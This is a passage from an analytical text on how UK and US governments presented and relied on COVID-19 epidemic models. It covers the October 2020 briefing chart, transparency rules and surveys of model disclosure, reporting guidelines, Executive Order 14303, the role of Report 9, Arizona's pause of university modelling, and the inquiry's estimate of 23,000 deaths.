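Cambridge (working with Public Health England), Imperial, LSHTM and Warwick had produced the curves between 9 and 19 October as preparatory work for a new reasonable worst case. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) lists their assumptions. They assumed that R started between 1.3 and 1.5, about its level in late September and early October, that winter contacts then raised transmission by about 10%, and that infection gave complete and permanent immunity. They also assumed that the government added no measures to those of early October, so the scenarios left out the three-tier system of local restrictions that began on 14 October. Neil Ferguson explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that the modellers had deliberately made these assumptions pessimistic.

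The slide's title gave the condition as "no changes in policy or behaviour". A viewer would naturally take that to mean the policy in force that evening, including the tiers, but the modellers meant the policy of three weeks earlier. The UK Government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) show that the slide also had a label in capitals saying the curves were scenarios. A viewer who read the label would still have had the wrong condition in mind.

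The three weeks mattered because growth had slowed. The health minister Lord Bethell told the Lords on 9 November that hospital admissions had been doubling every 14 days at the start of October and every 20 days by the end of the month (Hansard, 2020). Over 60 days, admissions grow about twentyfold if they double every 14 days, and eightfold if they double every 20 days.

Outsiders who wanted to check the chart had to read the numbers off its image. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, did this with software. For 1 November they got about 1,000 deaths from the Cambridge curve, 486 from Imperial's, 266 from LSHTM's and 234 from Warwick's. England was averaging just over 200 deaths a day. Howdon and Heneghan concluded that two of the four models had already failed.

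The defence that the scenarios were not offered as forecasts works for the December peak, because the government added measures, but not for 1 November. Most people who died that day had caught the virus before the tiers could have had much effect, so the scenarios' condition of no new measures more or less held for them. The Cambridge group's own weekly forecasts had also fallen by then, from 588 deaths for 30 October in the 12 October update to 241 for 5 November in the 28 October update.

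On 3 November, the day before the vote, Vallance and Whitty appeared before the Science and Technology Committee. The Conservative MP Andrew Griffith pointed out that the highest curve peaked at nearly double the next one, while the other three peaked within about 20% of each other, and asked which assumption explained the difference. Vallance called the curve an outlier but did not name the assumption. He said the groups' assumptions would be published in full, he hoped very soon. He told the committee to rely on the six-week projections, and apologised if the slides had confused people. SPI-M-O summarised the four scenarios as a peak of about 2,000 deaths a day, half the figure reported in the news.

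The government had to correct the next two slides, which showed the six-week projections. AOL's *Government criticised after errors emerge in key Covid-19 projections* (2020) gives the figures before and after the slides were reissued on 3 November.

| England, per day by 8 December | Central projection | Top of range, 31 October | Top of range, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | Just over 4,000 | Nearly 9,000 | Just over 6,000 |
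| Deaths | Just under 800 | More than 1,400 | About 1,000 |

The government maintained that the error did not affect the insights from the analysis. That is fair for the central projection, since 4,000 admissions a day would still have exceeded the spring peak of about 3,000. But the correction lowered the top of the range for deaths from well above the spring peak to about level with it. The ranges were interquartile, so they contained only the middle half of the projected outcomes. The modellers therefore gave a one-in-four chance of a number above the range, and viewers who took the range as the limit of what could happen were wrong both before and after the correction.

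In the Lords, the Conservative peer Lord Lilley complained that the errors all made the situation look more alarming, and he blamed groupthink. Bethell blamed how quickly officials had prepared the briefing. He also linked the correction to the publication of the data behind the chart. If he was right, this is slight evidence that publication helps people find mistakes.

### The regulator's three rules

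The Office for Statistics Regulation, which polices how British public bodies use statistics, responded on 5 November, the day the lockdown began. Humpherson, in *Ed Humpherson to Sir Patrick Vallance*, set out three things that governments should do:

1. Publish the data, or its sources, alongside any briefing that uses it.
2. When anyone refers to a model in public, particularly to inform a significant decision, publish its outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time.
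3. When a government justifies a key decision by statistics or internal management figures, make the underlying data available.

The briefing fell short on each count. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, the sources for its slides came out three days after the slides. Johnson referred to the reasonable worst case, but nobody had published its data and assumptions. Hospital capacity was one of the main reasons for the lockdown, but England did not routinely publish figures for it.

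The regulator accepted that governments cannot always publish before they speak, and asked them in that case to publish as soon as possible afterwards. Whitty (2020) told the committee's chair that the detailed data and projection models had appeared on 4 November, before the debate. MPs therefore had them for a matter of hours at most before they voted.

*Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of 'reasonable worst-case scenario'* (Osborne, 2020) reports Johnson's defence that the projections varied widely but the numbers of deaths and hospital patients were "irrefutable". Whitty had made much the same case to MPs, saying that most of his advice came from counts like the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital in England, which rose from 536 on 7 September to over 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 on 3 November. These counts were a good argument for the lockdown, and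 anyone could check them. But if they were enough to justify it, the officials could have left out the winter chart until its assumptions were ready.

Part of the delay arose because the person showing a chart on television could not release the material behind it. Vallance told MPs that the reasonable worst case belonged to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit. The detailed model assumptions had to come from the university groups. A government can avoid this by deciding before a briefing who has the authority to publish each item.

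Government departments have been slow to form the habit of citing their sources. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Intelligent transparency* (2025) still recommended that they cite and link to a source for every statistic they use in public. It also recommended that Downing Street review the training of political advisers and of the staff who schedule announcements.

### How much modellers disclosed

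Governments can publish only what modellers have written down. In *Call for transparency of COVID-19 models*, a letter in *Science* on 1 May 2020, Barton, Alberti and colleagues urged every COVID-19 modeller to post their code quickly in a permanent public archive, together with the parameter values and a description of the data it needs. They wrote that "proprietary black boxes" had no place in the crisis. They thought many people checking the code would catch errors that one team misses.

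The share of modellers who published enough for outsiders to judge their work depends on which models are counted. *Transparency Assessment of COVID-19 Models* (Jalali, DiGennaro and Sridhar, 2020) assessed 29 models that had drawn a lot of scientific attention or informed governments, using 27 criteria. Most did well on some points, such as reporting an uncertainty analysis. But about half were published without their code, and a quarter without their equations. Without the equations, a reader cannot do the kind of hand check that exposed the weak point of the Oxford model.

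The figures are lower for the field as a whole. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* (Zavalis and Ioannidis, 2022) examined 1,338 open-access papers, 216 from 2019 and 1,122 from 2021, of which 818 were about COVID-19. A program searched each paper for phrases such as "code available" and links to code archives. It found shared code in 21.5% of the papers and shared data in 24.8%.

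The researchers then checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. Of 29 papers that the program had marked as sharing code, 24 (82.8%) really did. Of 106 that it had marked as not sharing, 11 (10.4%) did after all. The corrected estimate combines the two:

0.215 × 0.828 + 0.785 × 0.104 = 26.0%

The same correction for data sharing gives 41.1%. This change is much bigger because about a quarter of the papers marked as not sharing data did share it, often through a link in a figure or an awkwardly worded sentence. The hand-checked samples were small, so by chance alone the code figure could be off by about five percentage points in either direction and the data figure by about seven.

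COVID-19 papers shared code more often than other infectious disease papers from 2021 (25.3% against 14.1% on the program's uncorrected count). Among model types, individual-based models had the highest rate, at 33.9%. The rate for compartmental models was only 20.4%, although the code for an SIR model may be a page long, so the length of the code does not explain why people keep it private. Journals seem to matter more for data. The program found shared data in 54.8% of papers in *PLOS ONE*, which requires authors to make their data available, against 22.5% in the journals outside the three largest. Some of that gap may come from standard wording that the program finds easily, but it suggests that requiring authors to share data works better than asking them to.

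Sharing a file does not guarantee that anyone can use it. The Infectious Disease Modeling Reproducibility Checklist has 22 questions about what someone else would need to get the same results. They cover the computer and operating system, the software, the description of the model, the code, the data, and how the team combined all of these to produce its results. For *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist (IDMRC)* (2023), Pokutnaya, Van Panhuis and colleagues had four reviewers separately apply the checklist to 46 COVID-19 papers from March to July 2020, 39 of them preprints.

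| What the paper provided | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Model description in the paper or its supplement | 92% |
| Input data open to anyone | 70% |
| Name of the software | 62% |
| All parameter values in one place | 39% |
| Code | 25% |
| Clear account of how the parts together produced the results | 19% |
| Version of the operating system | 2% |

The last row matters because CovidSim's original code reproduced Report 9 exactly only on a particular kind of Windows machine. The 39% matters more to most readers, because a parameter table takes no programming skill to write or read, and in most of these papers an outsider would have had to search for the values.

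The reviewers agreed closely on whether a paper named the operating system (0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement) but poorly on whether the data came in an easily reusable format (0.23). A checklist score for data therefore depends partly on who assigns it. Pokutnaya and colleagues also rechecked four preprints that had since appeared in journals. One had gained a missing software reference during peer review, and the other three had gained none of their missing items. Four papers is a very small sample, but the result gives no reason to expect peer review to add a missing parameter table.

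### Guidelines for forecasts and for government analysis

EPIFORGE 2020 is a 19-item reporting guideline for research papers that forecast epidemics. Under it, authors state what they are forecasting and how far ahead, describe their data and assumptions, explain the uncertainty in plain language, and compare the forecast with a simpler benchmark where they can. They publish the data and code or give a reason for withholding them. They also state whether they made the forecast in real time or afterwards, which is useful because the two are easy to confuse. For example, the Edinburgh group's CovidSim runs that closely matched the first wave were made after the deaths had happened.

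Pokutnaya and colleagues credit EPIFORGE with improving modelling papers, but find it too general for someone who wants to re-run the work, because it does not require details such as software versions. EPIFORGE is more useful for deciding whether to believe a forecast, and the reproducibility checklist for repeating the calculation. Neither fits a scenario projection perfectly, because a projection also needs a dated statement of its conditions.

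The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which revises a 2015 guide, is Britain's guidance for analysis inside government. It also covers analysis that departments commission from universities, and the commissioning department stays accountable for its quality. The guidance sets out four roles, each held by a person or group. The commissioner asks the question, the analyst does the work, the assurer checks it, and the approver decides whether the checking was good enough. On a quick job one person may take several roles, but never both analyst and assurer. In SPI-M-O's internal review, members examined one another's methods, as this separation intends, but nobody had to re-run another team's code.

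The assumptions log is the book's most useful tool for an outsider. For each assumption, the analyst records what it is, how much it affects the result, how reliable it is, when and why someone made it, and who signed it off. The list of inputs usually appended to a modelling paper leaves out the effect on the result and the reliability, which help readers decide which assumptions to check first.

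An assurance statement is a short account of the checks and the known limits of the analysis. When time is short, analysts should deal with the greatest risks first and tell the commissioner which risks remain. Separate, shorter guidance covers work too urgent even for that. If checking has been insufficient, the assurance statement must record this. Whitty's condition for using early papers was that their authors make clear what they left out, and the assurance statement requires someone to do so in writing.

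Some models cannot be explained this way. The book counts as a black box any model whose inner workings are hidden or too complicated to explain briefly, which includes commercial products and much machine learning. For these, it tells analysts to rely more on the design of the work and on specialists who examine the outputs. Analysts are also to test the model on data not used in training, compare it with independent reference cases, and keep checking that its performance has not drifted. In effect, outsiders have to judge an opaque model by its record, as Marchant and colleagues did with the IHME model. A new opaque model in the first weeks of an epidemic has no record, so outsiders have almost no basis for judging it.

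The AQuA Book's rules on publication are weaker than the regulator's. Departments "should" publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, and "may" publish the models themselves. In the book, "should" means comply or explain and "may" only gives permission, so a department could follow the rules without releasing any code. The rules date from the UK Government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023), which followed a request from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee for clear principles.

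A department may also keep a model off the list for reasons such as national security or commercial interests, or because people might change their behaviour if they knew about it. That last reason could cover almost any epidemic model. A projection of hospital admissions, for example, is likely to change behaviour, and governments often publish one for that purpose. If the exemption applied every time, the models that affect the most people would escape scrutiny. The exemption makes more sense for a model that a tax authority uses to choose whom to audit.

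### One checklist, in order

These guidelines overlap, so the list below combines them for a team with only two days. It starts with what an outsider needs first. The first six items don't require cleaning up code, and a careful team will already have most of the material in its working notes.

With the first public use of the result:

1. The claim in a sentence or two, with the quantity, the place, the dates, the kind of statement and the dated conditions. For the October chart it might have read: "If restrictions stay as they were in early October and R starts at 1.3 to 1.5, four models put the winter peak in England between roughly 2,000 and 4,000 deaths a day. This is a planning scenario and does not include the tier system."
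2. An assumptions log, sorted by how much each assumption changes the headline result, with a source for each or an admission that there is none.
3. The equations or rules of the model, and how the team fitted it.
4. The name, version and date of each dataset, and the numbers behind every chart, with the probability that each shaded band represents.
5. An assurance statement that sets out what someone independent of the team checked and what nobody had time to check.
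6. A version number, a contact who can issue corrections, and a date after which nobody should use the result without an update.

Within days:

7. The code, with its input files, software versions and random seeds, and instructions that regenerate the headline table. If the team has to withhold something, it gives the reason and supplies made-up data so that the program still runs.

For as long as people cite the result:

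8. All earlier versions, a dated list of corrections, and a comparison with what happened.

The Oxford model is a good test of the list because its team disclosed more than many others did, and readers still misunderstood it.

| Item | The Oxford release of March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Poor. The abstract gave substantial immunity as a finding, although a scenario with about 5% of people infected fitted equally well |
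| Assumptions | Half done. The list of inputs revealed that the share at risk of severe disease had no supporting study, but not how much the result depended on it |
| Method | Good. Three equations, in full |
| Data | Good. UK deaths from 5 to 19 March |
| Assurance | Missing. No published review existed when newspapers reported the study |
| Version and contact | Mixed. The team marked the draft as not final, but the contact was a public relations consultant |
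| Code | Promised for later |
| Corrections | A second version nine months afterwards, with a note on misinterpretation |

A log for item 2 needs only runs that the Oxford team had already made:

| Assumption | Source | Values tried | Share of UK infected by 19 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at risk of severe disease | None | 10% down to 0.1% | About 5% up to 68% |
| R0 (with 1% at risk) | Earlier studies | 2.25 up to 2.75 | 36% up to 40% |

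With that table on the first page, a reporter would have had trouble writing that half the country might have caught the virus without adding that the share might be one person in twenty. The missing code mattered much less for this model, because anyone could program its three equations in an afternoon. For CovidSim, the code matters more than such a table, because without it nobody could test how Report 9's policies compared.

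### Executive Order 14303

The United States has gone further than Britain and made some of these practices compulsory for federal agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on 23 May 2025. It covers federal employees who produce, use, interpret or communicate scientific information. Four of its rules bear directly on models:

- Agencies must publish the data and models behind "influential" scientific information, including source code, in a timely manner and as far as practicable. Information is influential if the agency reasonably expects it to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions.
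- Staff may not use the freedom of information exemption for internal deliberations to keep such a model secret, unless the head of the agency authorises it in writing after notifying the White House science office.
- Staff must be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and document how uncertainty carries through a model.
- Any public communication that uses a model should mention the assumptions that materially affect the result.

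The disclosure rule has exceptions for national security, for confidential personal and business information, and for models that agencies use to choose whom to investigate. An agency head can also ask for a waiver of any part of the order.

The case for these rules is strong. They cover much the same ground as Barton and colleagues' letter and the British regulator's three rules, and the surveys show what happens when disclosure is voluntary. The rule on stating assumptions would also have helped at the White House briefing of 31 March 2020, where Deborah Birx and Anthony Fauci gave different accounts of what the projection assumed. But the disclosure rule covers only models that an agency possesses, so it might not have applied to the IHME model, which belonged to a university institute. Agencies must apply the rules to contractors, but only as far as is practicable and lawful.

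The objections concern who enforces the rules. In each agency, a senior appointee, normally a political one, oversees the process for judging alleged violations. That process must provide for correcting scientific information, and the appointee may refer staff for discipline. Complaints under the order can be evaluated only through this process unless another law provides a different one.

The non-profit Center for Open Science has campaigned for years for open data and code, but its *COS Statement on “Restoring Gold Standard Science” Executive Order* (2025) calls the order counterproductive. The order defines gold standard science by nine qualities, including reproducibility, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. The Center argues that hardly any single study has all nine, so an appointee who dislikes a finding can nearly always find a fault in it. Because the order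 sets no standard for non-scientific information, the Center expects policymakers to reject imperfect evidence and rely on none.

Part of this criticism goes beyond the order's text. The Center warns that appointees could designate research as misconduct, but the order limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. An appointee who applied that definition faithfully could not punish a modeller merely for getting R0 wrong. The order also tells agencies to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, which does not require them to reject every study that misses one of the nine criteria.

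The Center's argument about discretion is stronger. The order tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. A reasonable worst case is deliberately precautionary, and a health department can use one to decide how many ventilators to buy. But a political appointee may end up deciding whether a projection that embarrasses the government is pertinent or overly precautionary. The order's preamble is not reassuring, because it asserts, without a source or a range, that opening schools with reasonable precautions would have had only minor effects on transmission.

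Britain separates the two functions. The Office for Statistics Regulation has criticised a minister, a chief scientist and a public inquiry in open letters, but it cannot discipline a modeller or strike out a result. This also makes it weaker, because a government can acknowledge the criticism and change nothing. A country that wanted the American disclosure rules without the American risk could keep the duty to publish code and assumptions, and have complaints judged by a body that ministers do not appoint or direct.

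The White House science office issued its guidance in June 2025, and agencies such as the National Institutes of Health published implementation plans that August. The order will make a difference to modelling if agencies post the source code of models that shape their decisions, including those whose results the administration dislikes, and grant few waivers.

### What disclosure costs

Private data is the most serious obstacle to publishing a model in full. A model of hospital admissions may draw on individual patients' records, and in a small district an admission date, age and postcode can identify someone. But a team can still publish the code and parameter values, which contain no patient records, along with totals for larger areas. It can then let a few approved checkers run the model on the full data in a secure setting. The Rapid Review Group and Codecheck show that there are people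 who could do this checking.

Licensed inputs are a smaller problem. CovidSim's original code needed a commercial map of where people live, which Imperial could not freely share. Modellers can easily name the dataset and its version, and a free substitute will usually be close enough for a checker to see whether the main result holds. Contracts for publicly funded models could ban inputs that others may not use, though this would sometimes mean accepting worse data.

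For modellers, the hardest part of publishing code is finding the staff time. In the spring of 2020 the same few people were building models, advising ministers and answering the press, and cleaning up old code competed with that work for their time. This is one reason to put code seventh on the list, after things that take hours, and to pay someone else to do it. The AQuA Book says managers should make time for checking and let teams refuse lower-value work. A programmer who joins the team at the start can keep the code fit to publish, which takes far less effort than cleaning it up afterwards.

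Disclosure can also lead to hostile misuse, as happened after the release of CovidSim's code, and can expose individuals. People angry about a result may target a checker named in the assurance statement. The UK's public inquiry recommended that scientific advisers get help with personal and online security, and the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) describes the advice that SAGE participants now receive. Where the risk is real, the statement can give the checker's institution and qualifications, and the checker's name can be disclosed only to the commissioner.

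But withholding code does not prevent this sort of attack. The critics of Report 9 first complained about the secrecy itself, and for six weeks Imperial could not answer them by pointing to the program. Releasing the code also helped the model's defenders, since John Carmack's favourable view of the code, the Cambridge certificate and the Edinburgh re-runs all depended on its release.

Governments worry more about frightening people or prompting them to act unwisely. Whitty told MPs that he favoured publishing as much as possible, but that the public can mistake an extreme planning scenario for a prediction. The same concern shaped the government's reply to the inquiry in March 2026. The inquiry had recommended that governments routinely publish technical advice and expert groups' minutes at the earliest opportunity in an emergency. The government agreed with the aim and promised to publish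 SAGE papers as soon as practicably possible, but it reserved the right to withhold advice where sharing it "could drive unintended or harmful outcomes". The government of the day would decide when that exception applied.

That is sometimes right, as with a paper explaining how someone could spread a pathogen deliberately, but projections can leak. By the time Johnson spoke on 31 October, someone had leaked the slides to the BBC, and Greg Clark told Vallance that the reasonable worst case had also reached the public through a leak. A leaked chart comes without its conditions, its ranges or anyone to explain them, so it is more likely to frighten people than the same chart published with a page of assumptions. SAGE began publishing its advice only on 29 May 2020, more than two months into the first lockdown, and until then outsiders had to judge the science mostly from press briefings and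 the modellers' own papers.

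## Using a model's results in a decision

On 16 March 2020, the day Imperial College London released Report 9, the UK government advised people to work from home and avoid unnecessary contact. A week later it made restrictions compulsory. Many supporters and opponents of the lockdown concluded that the model had caused it. Records that became public later indicate that Report 9 had a smaller role, because government advisers already had similar estimates and were changing course.

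### What advisers knew before Report 9

| Date (2020) | What advisers had |
|---|---|
| 11 February | Imperial's first estimate of the infection fatality rate |
| 28 February | A planning briefing with 80% of people infected and up to 1% of them dying |
| 2 March | SPI-M-O's estimate that 0.5% to 1% of infected people would die |
| 3 March | An LSHTM study of distancing, deaths and hospital demand |
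| 10 March | An Imperial paper on when to trigger restrictions |
| 13 March | News that SAGE's modelling data were five to seven days behind |
| 16 March | Report 9 |

If 80% of 67 million people caught the virus, SPI-M-O's fatality rates would imply about 270,000 to 540,000 deaths. Report 9's estimate of 510,000 for Great Britain was within that range, so it was no surprise to anyone who had already done this calculation. The journalists Grey and MacAskill describe the modelling committee's report of 2 March as a warning of more than 500,000 deaths. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the UK's public inquiry that it was clear as early as February that the NHS would not cope, and that civil servants would have known of the concern (BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*).

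Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social distance measures on deaths and peak demand*, fitted a model to the growth of the Wuhan epidemic, adapted it to England's population and contact patterns, and estimated how distancing would affect deaths and demand for hospital beds. A week later, Ferguson emailed the Imperial paper on triggering restrictions to Ben Warner, an adviser at 10 Downing Street. Ferguson was extremely keen for the prime minister to see and understand it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023).

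Ferguson thought the committees had been too slow to confirm such estimates. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he blamed the "conservatism" of SPI-M-O and SAGE in requiring comparable results from several independent groups. His example was the fatality rate, which his own team at Imperial published on 11 February and SPI-M-O included in its consensus statement only in March. The requirement delayed the estimate by about three weeks, but it was SPI-M-O's main safeguard against one team's mistakes. The delay may have done less harm in practice, since the planners were already using a rate of up to 1% on 28 February.

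The advice changed in mid-March because new information showed how close the crisis was. SAGE learned on 13 March that it had underestimated the number of cases, and Ferguson's team doubled its estimate of demand for intensive care at about the same time. SAGE's minutes for 16 March record that its advice on the speed of further measures had changed because of accumulating data, including data on critical care capacity. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* also says it was clear by 13 March that the existing plan to slow the spread risked overwhelming hospitals.

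Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, told the inquiry that models had not played a big part in moving the government towards lockdown. Simmons reports in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown's dodgy models* that Warner's written evidence partly supports this. Cummings presents himself as one of those who pushed Boris Johnson to change course, so he has a reason to play down the modellers' role. But for Report 9, the dates support his claim.

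British hospitals still had free beds in mid-March 2020, and the belief that they would run out came from projecting the epidemic's growth forward. Such a projection is a model, even if someone does it on a whiteboard, so acting on that belief meant relying on a model. Report 9 probably mattered most outside the government's advisory committees, because it gave the public a number and an explicit recommendation while SAGE's own advice was still unpublished.

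### How expected policy shaped the models

Policy also influenced modelling, and in early March this may have mattered more. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second volume of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report, found that advisers did not always know what the government was trying to achieve or which measures it would refuse to consider, so they studied the measures they thought likely to be acceptable. John Edmunds, one of the LSHTM modellers, told the inquiry that SPI-M-O had spent too little time studying lockdowns in early March because he did not know whether ministers would accept anything so drastic.

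The summary of her report, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), goes further, stating that SAGE's participants did not model a lockdown until mid-March because they did not believe it would be palatable. This is hard to reconcile fully with the LSHTM study of 3 March, which did examine distancing, though distancing can mean much less than a lockdown. Either way, ministers could not compare a lockdown with other options because nobody had analysed it, and modellers were waiting for a sign that ministers wanted it.

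Later in the pandemic, modellers received too many questions. Patrick Vallance told the inquiry that officials asked for more detailed answers than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Departments also approached the subgroups directly. Chris Whitty thought that a single group of senior scientists and policymakers should have sorted the requests from the start. The government set up such a process in the summer of 2020. From December, the head of the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which gave modellers a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

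Decision-makers also need a chance to ask questions, such as which input most affects a model's result, and they cannot do so if they see only a summary. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, set up a separate Scottish advisory group partly because her ministers could not question SAGE's participants directly. In Northern Ireland, nobody produced a digest of SAGE's papers for ministers until 27 April, five weeks into the lockdown, when the health department's chief scientific adviser set up a group to do so.

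Officials who observed SAGE meetings gave useful accounts of the discussion, but Hallett concluded that decision-makers should always go back to the minutes and papers for the authoritative advice. Otherwise, a minister can hear a model's number without its conditions and uncertainties.

### Arizona's choice between models

Officials with several models to choose from can pick the one that supports what they already want to do. Arizona's health department had been working with about two dozen academics from Arizona State University and the University of Arizona. On 4 May 2020 the governor, Doug Ducey, brought forward the reopening of businesses, allowing hairdressers to open that Friday and restaurants to resume table service the following Monday. That evening, the *Washington Post* reported, a department official emailed the academics telling them to "pause" all work on projections and modelling.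 The department also withdrew special datasets it had been sharing with them.

The university team's results were inconvenient because only one of the reopening dates it had tested, the end of May, avoided a steep rise in cases. The department planned to rely instead on a non-public model from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Officials defended the choice by citing the model's accuracy.

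Researchers at Arizona State said they would carry on, and on 7 May, after national press coverage, the department resumed the partnership. Cases in Arizona rose steeply in June. On 29 June Ducey ordered bars, gyms and cinemas to close again.

The June surge is fair evidence for the university team's warning, since the state did reopen before the end of May. It does not show that the federal model was worse, because FEMA's projections may also have included a surge, and the state may have decided that reopening was worth it. The main fault in the decision was that outsiders had no way to find out. When the White House relied on the IHME model a few weeks earlier, critics could at least check the published numbers against what happened.

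A health department may prefer one model, but this one could have published the federal projections next to the universities', said which had been closer to recent hospital admissions, and let both teams continue. The universities' work cost the state little, and stopping it would have removed the best check on the model officials had chosen. The timing made the decision worse, because a department that drops a model on the day the economy reopens will have trouble persuading people that accuracy was the reason.

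### False precision

In June 2020, Andrea Saltelli of the University of Bergen and 21 colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature* on the relationship between modellers and politicians. They asked modellers to examine their assumptions, avoid adding complexity for its own sake, consider how their interests and methods frame the question, think about the consequences of producing a number, and admit what they do not know.

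*Role models* (Vowles, 2020) summarises the group's complaint that bold claims by some modellers had helped politicians justify decisions they had already made and shift responsibility for them. Saltelli wanted new social norms to stop modellers from projecting more certainty than their models deserved, and politicians from handing their accountability to "models of their choosing". Arizona fits the concern about politicians well. Andrew Stirling, a co-author at the University of Sussex, warned that too much respect for single numbers can push modelling "away from being roughly right toward being precisely wrong".

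The group's main example was the figure of 510,000 deaths. The criticism is fair, because Report 9's headline left out the uncertainty in the fatality rate. Their other example was a projection by the World Health Organization's African office of 83,000 to 190,000 deaths on the continent in the first year if containment failed. As summarised, the criticism gave only the upper figure and left out the condition, the same mistake that newspapers made with Report 9.

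Ranges alone would not have solved the problem. IHME published an interval with every projection, but the intervals were often too narrow. The sensitivity analysis that the manifesto calls for is more useful to a minister because it shows which assumptions matter. But the EasyVVUQ team's analysis of CovidSim took thousands of runs on a supercomputer, so a minister with two days to decide could not have waited for a full analysis.

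### Did leaders know enough to lock down?

The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant took the complaint about evidence much further in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* (2020). They accept that a lockdown can be justified in principle, but argue that governments in spring 2020 had not done what was needed to justify one.

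Their argument starts from a presumption in favour of liberty. A lockdown takes basic freedoms from millions of people who have done nothing wrong, so the officials who impose it carry a burden of proof that grows with the severity of the restriction. Officials also have an epistemic duty to gather and weigh evidence properly before they act. Jurors have a similar duty, and they wrong a defendant if they convict him on a guess, even if he is guilty. The philosophers thought that the available data on the virus, the projections based on them and the evidence that lockdowns worked were all too weak, and that leaders had not shown that the benefits exceeded the harms. The duty continues after the decision, so a government that keeps restrictions in place has to keep collecting evidence for them.

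Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White replied in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (2021), mostly disputing the facts rather than the moral principle. They argued that Winsberg and his co-authors had not supported their claims that the projections were inadequate, that epidemiologists were biased, that there was too little evidence that lockdowns worked, or that lockdowns did more harm than good. They considered it still an open question whether lockdowns were justified.

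Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant replied that this criticism attacked a position they had not taken. The reply has some force, because on their view the government carries the burden of proof and has failed if nobody can say whether the lockdown was justified. The disagreement is then about whether the burden should fall so heavily on one side. During a fast epidemic, a government that waits for better evidence is also making a choice, and people will die because of it. If infections double every three days, waiting a week multiplies them by about five. A week of unnecessary lockdown also does harm, but a government can end the lockdown.

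One way to decide without waiting for certainty is to find how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision. According to Report 9, even the best mitigation policy would have needed about eight times the available critical care beds. If demand for beds is proportional to the infection fatality rate, then lowering the rate from 0.9% to 0.4%, the bottom of the credible interval, would still leave demand at three to four times the supply. The rate would have to be about 0.11% for there to be enough beds, slightly below the 0.14% in the Oxford model's middle scenario.

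In March 2020 leaders needed to know whether the virus killed 0.9% or 0.1% of the people it infected, but they did not need to distinguish 0.5% from 1%. Ferguson told MPs on 25 March that SAGE had considered assumptions like the Oxford team's and ruled them out, and Lombardy's hospitals were already overflowing. The evidence on that question was reasonably good, though most of it was unpublished. The calculation also depends on Report 9's own estimate of how many patients would need critical care.

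Ministers had much weaker evidence about the harms of lockdown than about its benefits. Ferguson's team had deliberately left out the economic and ethical consequences of suppression, and SAGE gave only scientific advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four UK governments had looked seriously enough at the wider effects of a lockdown, particularly on vulnerable people and on children whose schools closed, and that none had a strategy for ending it (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant's criticism is strongest on this point. Ordering an emergency lockdown was reasonable on the evidence available on 23 March, but extending it for months was harder to justify without a comparable effort to estimate the harm.

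The UK handled uncertainty better in 2021. According to the UK Government's *Chapter 5*, modelling influenced the "roadmap" out of that year's lockdown. The government relaxed restrictions in steps at least five weeks apart, which allowed four weeks to see the effect in the data and one to give people notice. When the Delta variant spread, ministers delayed the last step by four weeks so that more people could get vaccinated. Each step gave them new data to compare with the projections, so they did not have to trust one projection for the whole summer.

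Whether to use a worst case or a likely outcome also depends on the decision. Six days after the first lockdown began, the UK Government's *Reasonable Worst Case Planning Scenario* put direct deaths in the first wave at 50,000, while Ferguson had just forecast no more than 20,000. England alone recorded about 48,000 by 1 July. Anyone arranging mortuaries or protective equipment was right to use the worst case, since running out would have been far worse than having too much. It would be a poor guide to whether a lockdown did more good than harm, because that decision requires estimates of the likely outcome with and without one.

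### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Unlike the ministers, the inquiry knew what had happened and had to work out what a different decision would have achieved. Hallett concluded that the government should have locked down one week earlier, and that doing so would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

The Office for Statistics Regulation traced the figure to evidence from Ferguson, who gave a reduction of 48%, and to an academic paper, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (*Science Translational Medicine*, 2021). The inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself by subtracting the modelled number of deaths from the actual number. In the paper, Knock, Whittles and colleagues fitted a compartmental model, with care homes represented separately, to data from each English region. The model estimated 48,600 deaths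 in the first wave, and 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400) with a lockdown one week earlier.

An earlier lockdown could have prevented an estimated 23,000 deaths, but the interval runs from 10,000 to 33,000, or 21% to 67% of the total. The inquiry's short summary and press release both omit this range.

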